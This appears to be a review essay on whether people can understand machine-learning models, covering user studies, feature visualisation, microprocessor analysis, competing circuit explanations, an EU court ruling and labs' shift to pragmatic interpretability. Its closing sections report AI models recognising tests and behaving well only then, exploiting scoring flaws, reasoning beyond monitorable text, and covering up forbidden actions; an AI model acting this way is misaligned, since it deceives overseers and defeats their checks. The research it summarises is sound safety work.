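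This seems to contradict the apartment experiments, but the test was much less sensitive. Each person made only one prediction per model, choosing between two answers. Someone who works in a school can often tell that a student with a poor record is at risk without knowing anything about the model. Everyone, including the people with an opaque model, also saw a summary of how important each variable was. Bell and colleagues add that their question about importance confused some participants, who named the variable that mattered most for the case in front of them.

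The result is therefore some evidence that a formula or tree diagram adds little for someone who already has a short summary and only needs to guess a yes-or-no output. It does little to show that people understand opaque models as well as readable ones.

### Reading more than a display states

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) asked whether people know what a display leaves out. They tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models predicted whether a person was at high risk of a chronic disease from up to seven measurements, such as blood glucose and body mass index (BMI).

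Each participant saw four displays of either a logistic regression or a decision tree:

- the model itself, as an equation with a table of coefficients or as a tree diagram
- a bar chart of how important each variable is to the model
- a map of how one person's prediction changes as two of the variables change
- a sentence stating which changes would reverse one person's prediction

For each display, participants judged one statement that the display could settle and one that it couldn't. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer", so random guesses would be right a third of the time.

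When the display contained the answer, 85% of people judged the statement correctly with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the sentence and 50% with the model itself. The last was the only display that contained the whole model, and people also rated it harder to understand than the map or the bar chart.

Participants did much worse on statements that a display could not settle. The sentence about reversing a prediction had the best result of the four displays, with 39% correctly answering "cannot infer". The bar chart shows that a variable matters but not whether raising it increases or lowers the risk, yet most participants still judged a statement about this to be true or false. They may have relied on what they already believed about health, which Cheng and colleagues tried to prevent by hiding variable names.

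People who read too much into the bar chart or the model were on average more confident than people who recognised that the chart didn't contain the answer. An easy-to-read display can therefore leave readers sure of something it doesn't show. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating a display's limitations and combining it with other displays that fill the gaps.

### Weights for wine, rules for mushrooms

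Earlier studies had conflicting results on whether people understand weights or rules better. One found that rules helped people predict a model's output with less effort, and another found that weights from LIME helped more. Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, collected 27,600 trials from 340 people to find out why the results differed.

The participants predicted how a neural network would classify wines as high or low quality, or mushrooms as edible or poisonous, from six variables. In other trials, they had to change one variable so that the network would give the opposite answer. For help, they had the weights of a logistic regression, the rules of a decision tree, or both. The regression and the tree were simpler models that imitated the network, so neither showed the network's own internals. But reading them is much the same task as reading a regression or tree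 that makes the predictions itself.

Weights helped most with wine, where the variables' effects are roughly linear, and rules helped most with mushrooms, where they aren't. The better display therefore depends on the data as well as the reader, which explains some of the disagreement between earlier studies.

People predicted the network's answers much less accurately when they had to recall the decision tree's rules than when they could read them. There was no such gap with weights. A rough memory of which variables count most is still useful, but using a tree requires remembering the right cut-offs in the right order.

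Working out what change to the input would change the network's answer was harder than predicting the answer. In the flat-price model, a 10-year-old flat of 80 square metres is priced at 255,000. To find out how much smaller it must be to be priced at 225,000, a reader has to work backwards, dividing the 30,000 difference by 3,000 per square metre to get 10 square metres. With a decision tree, the reader has to find a cut-off that the case could cross to reach a leaf with a different answer.

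Bin Rawshan and colleagues also interviewed 24 students about how they used the displays. When shown weights, some roughly calculated the total, while others just looked for the largest contributions. In the researchers' computer simulation of the readers, the rough calculation did worse when the numbers were large.

### Seven weeks with a readable thermostat

In all these experiments, people studied the model because the researchers asked them to. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) examines what happens when people live with a readable model and have other things to do. McAreavey, Liu and colleagues installed smart radiator valves in ten British homes for seven weeks and interviewed the 18 people who used them.

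The valve's software learns how far a household wants to lower the heating when energy is expensive. Its model is a straight line with two parameters, the temperature the household would choose if energy were free and the number of degrees it gives up for each penny on the price. The starting values give

temperature = 22 − 0.245 × price

so at 20 pence per unit the model sets 17.1 degrees. Each time somebody adjusts the temperature by hand, the software updates the line.

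The participants in McAreavey and colleagues' study generally understood that the thermostat lowered the temperature when prices rose and learned from their adjustments. In an earlier study of a similar thermostat, several users wrongly thought it was learning which temperature they liked at each time of day. McAreavey and colleagues found no sign of this mistake, though they can't tell which of their design changes prevented it. But they found no particular evidence that people understood how an adjustment changed the model.

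Some parts of the display confused people. A shaded region around the line showed the model's uncertainty, but one couple took it for a range of safe or comfortable temperatures. Two people questioned how the system could predict what temperature they would prefer if energy were free, since they had never set the heating that high. The prediction comes from extending the line to a price of zero. Nobody noticed that two of the detailed charts were versions of simpler ones elsewhere in the software.

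After three weeks, participants ranked six parts of the software from 6 (most used) to 1 (least used). The page of detailed charts came last, with an average of 1.46. One man thought "four graphs for a radiator" was too much. Others complained of information overload or didn't care how the system worked as long as they were comfortable.

The researchers then simulated attacks, for example by feeding the software false temperature choices, and asked participants to look out for them. Participants still used the detailed charts least. To find out what had gone wrong, they relied more on a written log of changes, which had been one of the less popular parts before the attacks.

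However, the charts made it easy for two participants to raise a good criticism of the model's design. They noticed that the line was straight and objected that it should curve or level off at some minimum temperature.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks. People who see two coefficients can guess a price more accurately, which a test with many numerical answers will detect but a single yes-or-no question may not. The same coefficients can make it harder to notice a strange apartment, because people have to pay attention to the apartment to notice that it is strange.

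The size of the model also matters. A person can remember two coefficients and apply them to the next case, but people shown eight were worse at predicting the model than people shown none. But a small model doesn't guarantee understanding. The thermostat had only two parameters, but its charts also covered uncertainty and learning, and people misread those parts.

Education seems to matter less than one might expect. Participants with a degree answered more of Cheng and colleagues' questions correctly, but the displays didn't help them significantly more or less than they helped others. Readers' goals may matter more. A researcher looking for a model's weak point has much more reason to study its internals than someone who just wants a warm room.

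Researchers have much less evidence about specialists than about lay people. McAreavey and colleagues cite a survey that found 126 quantitative studies of how people use explanations, of which 110 tested only lay people and 6 tested only experts in technology or the subject matter. The results for lay people may not carry over to engineers and auditors, who are the most likely to work with a model's internals.

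### Predicting a neuron's activity from pictures

Researchers have also tested whether people can learn what a unit in a neural network responds to. In 2021 Judy Borowski and colleagues compared feature visualisations, which are images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible, with photographs that strongly activate it. Participants studied one kind of image and then chose which of two new photographs would activate the unit more.

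People were right 82% of the time with generated images and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. The advantage of photographs held for experts and lay people, and in most layers of the network. When participants saw only one example image, they were right 65% of the time with generated images and 73% with photographs.

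Generated images therefore contain useful information, but an easier method works better. The test was also fairly easy, because one of the new photographs activated the unit very strongly and the other very weakly, so a score of 92% doesn't mean people could predict the unit's response to a typical photograph.

Defenders of feature visualisation could reply that its purpose is to show what causes a unit to respond. A photograph often fits several descriptions, while a generated image might contain only the part that matters. Roland Zimmermann and colleagues tested this later in 2021 by asking people which of two patches of a photograph would change the unit's activation more if it were covered. People were right 60% of the time with no example images, 68% with generated ones and 66–67% with alternatives such as ordinary photographs, so the generated images had no substantial advantage over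 the alternatives. As with wine and mushrooms, predicting the effect of a change was harder than predicting a response.

In 2023 Zimmermann and two colleagues used the first kind of test on nine image models and collected more than 130,000 responses. None of the newer models was easier to understand than InceptionV1, from 2014, even though some were much larger or had trained on far more data. The same test would be a good way to check Cammarata's claim that a redesigned InceptionV1 is much easier to interpret.

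### A dashboard of what a chatbot assumes about its user

Software can present activations in a simpler form for the many chatbot users who will never look at a neuron. In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that shows users a chatbot's estimates of their age, gender, education and wealth. Probes read these estimates from the activations of an open-weight Llama model during the conversation. Users could also change an estimate and see how the answers changed.

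The 19 people who tried the dashboard generally liked seeing the guesses. They said they felt more in control, and the dashboard helped them notice biased answers. As in the admissions experiment, being able to change something may have been as valuable as seeing it. But the study was small, and much of the evidence is about how people felt about the dashboard, not how well they could predict the chatbot's behaviour.

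### Designing a chatbot with its traits on display

In a controlled experiment, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (*Neural Transparency*, 2025) asked 80 people to write a system prompt, the standing instructions that set a chatbot's behaviour, for an emotional-support chatbot. The software then used the model's activations to predict the chatbot's personality, and 42 of the participants saw the prediction before they began chatting.

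To measure a trait such as empathy, the researchers had the small model Llama-3.2-3B answer questions under instructions to be empathetic and under instructions to be cold. The difference between the average activations in the two cases is a simple probe for empathy. The software applies this probe to the last token of a participant's prompt and shows the score as a segment of a circular chart, which extends further when the predicted trait is stronger.

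Before seeing any chart, all 80 participants predicted their chatbots' traits. Their predictions correlated with the scores, but differed significantly from them on 11 of the 15 traits that the researchers could analyse. People expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, honest and funny than the scores indicated, and less serious and less sycophantic (inclined to flatter or agree with the user).

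Karny and colleagues compared people's predictions with the scores, not with what the chatbots went on to say. Their experiment therefore doesn't quite show what they conclude, that people systematically misjudge how their chatbots will behave. The researchers had checked the scores on prompts that another model wrote to express each trait at five levels. The scores matched these levels well for empathy and formality but only weakly for making things up, where the level explained about a third of the variation in scores.

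The scales are another problem, because Karny and colleagues set the top of each one using prompts written to be as extreme as possible. A participant who rated a chatbot's empathy at 9 out of 10 may have meant only that it would be very kind. The researchers acknowledge that converting the ratings to the same scale as the scores may have made people's predictions look too extreme.

The chart did not change what people designed. Participants who saw it wrote 1.64 different prompts on average, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and their final chatbots had similar scores on every trait. They also did not feel better able to predict unintended behaviour. They nevertheless rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and 6.05 for wanting to see it again. Designing an emotional-support chatbot may have been too easy a task for the chart to make a difference, and ten minutes of conversation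 left little time for revisions.

After the chats, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7, compared with 5.13 in the other group. The difference is barely statistically significant, and Karny and colleagues attribute it to the chart. But the group with the chart had also given slightly higher ratings before seeing it, and the change from before to after did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers made ten such comparisons on the questionnaire. If these were independent and the chart had no effect, at least one would look significant about 40% of the time.

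Even a clear rise in trust would not show that people understood their chatbots better, because the two groups made similar chatbots and the people with the chart had no better reason to trust theirs. A more informative experiment would test whether the chart raises trust in reliable chatbots and lowers it in unreliable ones. One participant's experience suggests that this can happen. This person had asked for truth and honesty, saw on the chart that the chatbot was not prioritizing either, and then received false information from it.

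## Why access to everything is not yet understanding

A model's weights and its input determine every activation and the output. (Chatbot software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the input here includes the random numbers it draws.) One could therefore argue that whoever has the weights and the input already has the explanation.

The premise is true, but the conclusion follows only if anyone who has the information that settles a question also knows the answer. This is false even in arithmetic. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, but someone who has the number still has to find them.

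With a very small model, finding the explanation takes so little work that the work is easy to overlook. A reader who studies the six weights of the two-neuron network will soon see that it computes the distance between two numbers, but the reader supplies the idea of distance, which isn't one of the weights. *Seeing without knowing*, an article on holding algorithms to account, criticises a broader version of the same mistake, which is to equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it.

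### Doing the calculation by hand

A language model with 8 billion weights, such as Llama 3.1 8B, performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token. A person doing one per second without stopping would need about 250 years for one token and 25,000 years for a hundred-token reply, so models of this size are not simulatable in Lipton's sense.

Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast for people to follow, yet they can understand it by examining it afterwards. Creel (2020) therefore argues in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that speed is irrelevant to whether people can understand a computation. The paper replies to the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who described computations as opaque when they are too fast and complex for people to follow.

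Slowing a calculation down doesn't make it understandable either. Each step of the 250-year calculation is trivial, but at the end the person would have 8 billion products and one token. They would still have to work out which products mattered, what those products stood for, and what would have changed the result.

### A chip with every transistor on record

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested how much complete access helps, using a system that people already understand. Many neuroscientists hope that larger, more detailed recordings will reveal how the brain works. Nobody knows the right answer for the brain, so Jonas and Kording applied neuroscience's standard methods to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and Commodore 64.

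Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its transistors connect. Jonas and Kording could therefore simulate it, record the state of all 3,510 transistors in the reconstruction, and change anything they liked. They studied it as it started up the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

The researchers first disabled the transistors one at a time, much as neuroscientists study the effects of brain damage, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Another 186 transistors were each necessary for just one game. The transistors do simple, general jobs, such as helping to add numbers, but someone who knew only these results might conclude that the chip has special Donkey Kong transistors. The results probably wouldn't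 carry over to other games.

Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel the chip had just displayed. A few transistors responded strongly to certain levels of brightness. In a brain, that response might suggest that a neuron represents brightness. But the researchers knew that the five transistors they presented had no direct connection with pixel brightness. The pattern probably came from differences between stages of the game. Anyone who labels a neuron in a language model by the texts that activate it risks mistaking a similar correlation for what the neuron represents.

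The other methods had similar problems:

| Method | What it suggested | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | The chip has several types of transistor | It has only one physical type |
| Average the activity in each region | Regions have rhythms like those in brain recordings | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | In Pitfall, the accumulator doesn't affect the registers (both hold numbers during a calculation) | It does affect them |
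| Summarise all activity as six components | Some components follow the chip's clock and its signal for reading or writing memory | Both signals are real but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Students of electrical engineering learn that a processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out and moves on to the next. They also learn that the part that does arithmetic contains adders, which are made of logic gates, each made of a few transistors. The methods found real patterns in the data but missed this hierarchy and fell short of what students learn.

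Jonas and Kording blame the methods, not the access, and they don't think the chip is beyond understanding. They argue that disabling transistors would have been much more informative if they had also controlled which instructions the chip was executing. Better theory would have helped too, because a researcher who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. They also point out that the simulation would have been impossible without the complete wiring diagram.

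Researchers who study language models already follow some of this advice. They compare prompts such as "The parents" and "The parent" to isolate one small piece of grammar. The study therefore shows only that complete data can't replace a good method, not that their methods fail. A processor is also easier to understand in one respect, because people designed its modules and know what they are for. Training a neural network doesn't produce a plan of this kind.

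### The algorithm, the code and the run

Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional transparency* means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. *Structural transparency* means knowing how the program's code carries out that algorithm, which takes more than being able to read the code. *Run transparency* means knowing what happened in a particular run of the program, with the hardware and data used.

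Having one kind of knowledge doesn't guarantee the others. Programmers can write the same algorithm in many ways, so someone can know the algorithm without knowing the code. Jonas and Kording had an almost perfect record of each run, but their methods didn't reveal the algorithm.

Anyone with a language model's weights is in a similar position. They can record every activation for a prompt and print the weights, the nearest thing a network has to code, but they still have to discover what algorithm the weights carry out and how. Researchers have done this for the small transformer that adds numbers modulo 113. Knowing how a model was trained isn't enough to identify the algorithm it learned, because, as Creel notes, the training procedure is a different algorithm.

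The kind of transparency people need depends on the task. Creel gives the example of physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, where software discards all but 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second. The physicists want to understand the algorithm that decides what to discard, since a mistake there could make them miss a discovery. A record of every step wouldn't be enough by itself for them to understand the algorithm.

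Some systems may not follow a tidy algorithm. Climate models, for example, accumulate kludges, local fixes that make the model work but have no theoretical justification. A description of the model's main algorithm leaves out these fixes, even though they affect its results. Neural networks could contain many similar fixes, since training keeps whatever reduces the error.

### Thousands of accounts of one small network

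An algorithm that fits a network may not be the only one that does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks trained on logic functions such as XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The networks were small enough that the researchers could list huge numbers of possible explanations and test them all.

Knowing all the two-neuron network's weights and every possible input doesn't settle which explanation of it is right. If its inputs are always 0 or 1, the distance between them is the same as their XOR. The first neuron is active for (1, 0) and the second for (0, 1), and the output is the sum of the two activations. We could describe this last step as OR, which gives 1 if at least one neuron is active, or as another XOR. The two descriptions differ only when both neurons are active, which no input causes.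 If we force both neurons to 1, the output is 2, which matches neither description.

In an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that each compute XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. Each circuit's neurons could be interpreted as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The researchers also took two different algorithms for XOR and searched the network for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's steps, even when the activations were changed. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 matches in total.

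The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median rose from 38 to about 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers left out the largest circuits. They also trained a bigger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

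More access wouldn't help choose between these explanations, because Méloux and colleagues already had complete access. Whether this is a problem depends on what the explanation is for. If all the explanations predict the same effects from the changes an engineer wants to make, the engineer can use any of them. But someone who wants to know whether a model really reasons in a certain way needs to know which one is right.

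Stricter tests would probably rule out many candidates. A circuit passed if it worked on its own, even if the network would work just as well without it. The completeness score that Arora and colleagues use would detect such a circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it omits, or to satisfy several criteria at once. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation is enough. In their experiments, doing so didn't narrow the candidates to one, and one extra neuron seems a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

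Large models might also allow fewer alternative explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four functions. They accept that language models may differ from their tiny networks, but argue that someone would have to show why the problem disappears.

Testing may also never rule out all but one explanation. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but predict the same results.

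### Whether a formula explains a refusal

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on whether a company can explain a decision by handing over the formula behind it.

A mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which found that she wasn't creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score and said it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally. But the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

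A court in Vienna had to decide what else the agency had to give CK, and appointed an expert. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule over about a year, so that CK could check the answer.

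The Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which ruled that EU data protection law gives people like CK a right to an explanation of how an automated system used their data to reach its result. Neither "the mere communication of a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

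The main purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell CK how much different data about her would have changed the result. An agency could work this out by running its model on altered data, without anyone examining the model's internals.

The formula is still useful, because the judgment is about what a person needs to challenge a decision. CK can't tell whether a plain explanation is true, and the information the agency gave her seems to have contradicted its real assessment. If a company considers the information a trade secret, the judgment requires it to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. With the formula and CK's data, an expert working for the court could recalculate her score and compare it with what the agency told her.

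### Two teams change course

In December 2025, Smith, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that their team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to what they call pragmatic interpretability. They now choose a concrete problem in AI safety, try the simplest methods first and measure whether a method helps.

One reason was the DeepMind team's disappointment with its own progress and that of others. Sparse autoencoders still reconstruct activations imperfectly, and the team sees no sign that this will change. It had spent much of 2024 improving them without knowing how small the error would have to be. Networks can also compensate when researchers switch off a part, which makes such experiments hard to interpret. Models increasingly use tools and work through long exchanges, so there is much more to explain than how they choose a single token.

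The other reason was that newer models show behaviour that matters for safety, such as recognising when they are being tested or exploiting flaws in how people score them, so researchers can study these problems directly.

Lindsey, who described a similar change at Anthropic in December 2026, also gives current reasons for studying models' internals. Developers look for problems by reading what a model writes, including its reasoning, but newer models can do more without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude and other AI systems have also directed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic wants to use models' internals to find out why.

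The DeepMind team doesn't want work on complete accounts to stop, and calls it one bet among several. Some critics think it deserves more. One commenter on the team's post argued that curiosity often drives the most important scientific work, and that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps.

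*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to how the pragmatic approach judges methods. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, but the approach tests methods that do so on the same task as methods that don't. It therefore favors methods that score well, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

The DeepMind team says a test can measure understanding. For example, someone who understands why a model acts deceptively should be able to find a small change to the prompt that stops the deception. This seems a reasonable standard for any finished explanation, but it may be too strict for early work, which could take years to produce one.

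Evidence published since the DeepMind post is mixed. Superposition, one of the obstacles the team listed to a complete account, may be a smaller problem than it seemed if most neurons turn out to be readable. But if many incompatible explanations fit a large network equally well, as they do in the tiny ones, researchers seeking a complete account would also need a way to choose between them.

### What access allows without a full account

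Checking an explanation is usually much easier than finding one, as with the factors of 8,051. If someone claims that a particular neuron makes a model write "John", anyone with the weights can switch that neuron off and see whether the model still writes it. This test can show that an explanation is false, though it may not rule out every rival explanation.

People can also use a model's internals to change its behaviour without fully understanding the model. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behaviour on its existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well because it recognised them. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts to find a direction for recognising tests, then subtracted this direction while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%.

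Smith, Nanda and colleagues use this as their main example of what partial understanding can achieve. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple method, despite years of research on them. The DeepMind team also warns that it is hard to tell whether behaviour changes because the model no longer recognises the test or because changing its activations has a side effect. The 8% is therefore good evidence that the original 0% was misleading, but a less reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use.

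When developers publish a model's weights, outsiders can check claims about it, as inneratom-ai did with Goodfire's figure for how few neurons a prediction needs. That check didn't require a complete explanation of how any model works.

The Court of Justice's solution for trade secrets suggests a compromise for closed models, in which a court or regulator examines the model without making it public. The judgment applies only to automated decisions about individuals, such as the one that denied CK a phone contract.
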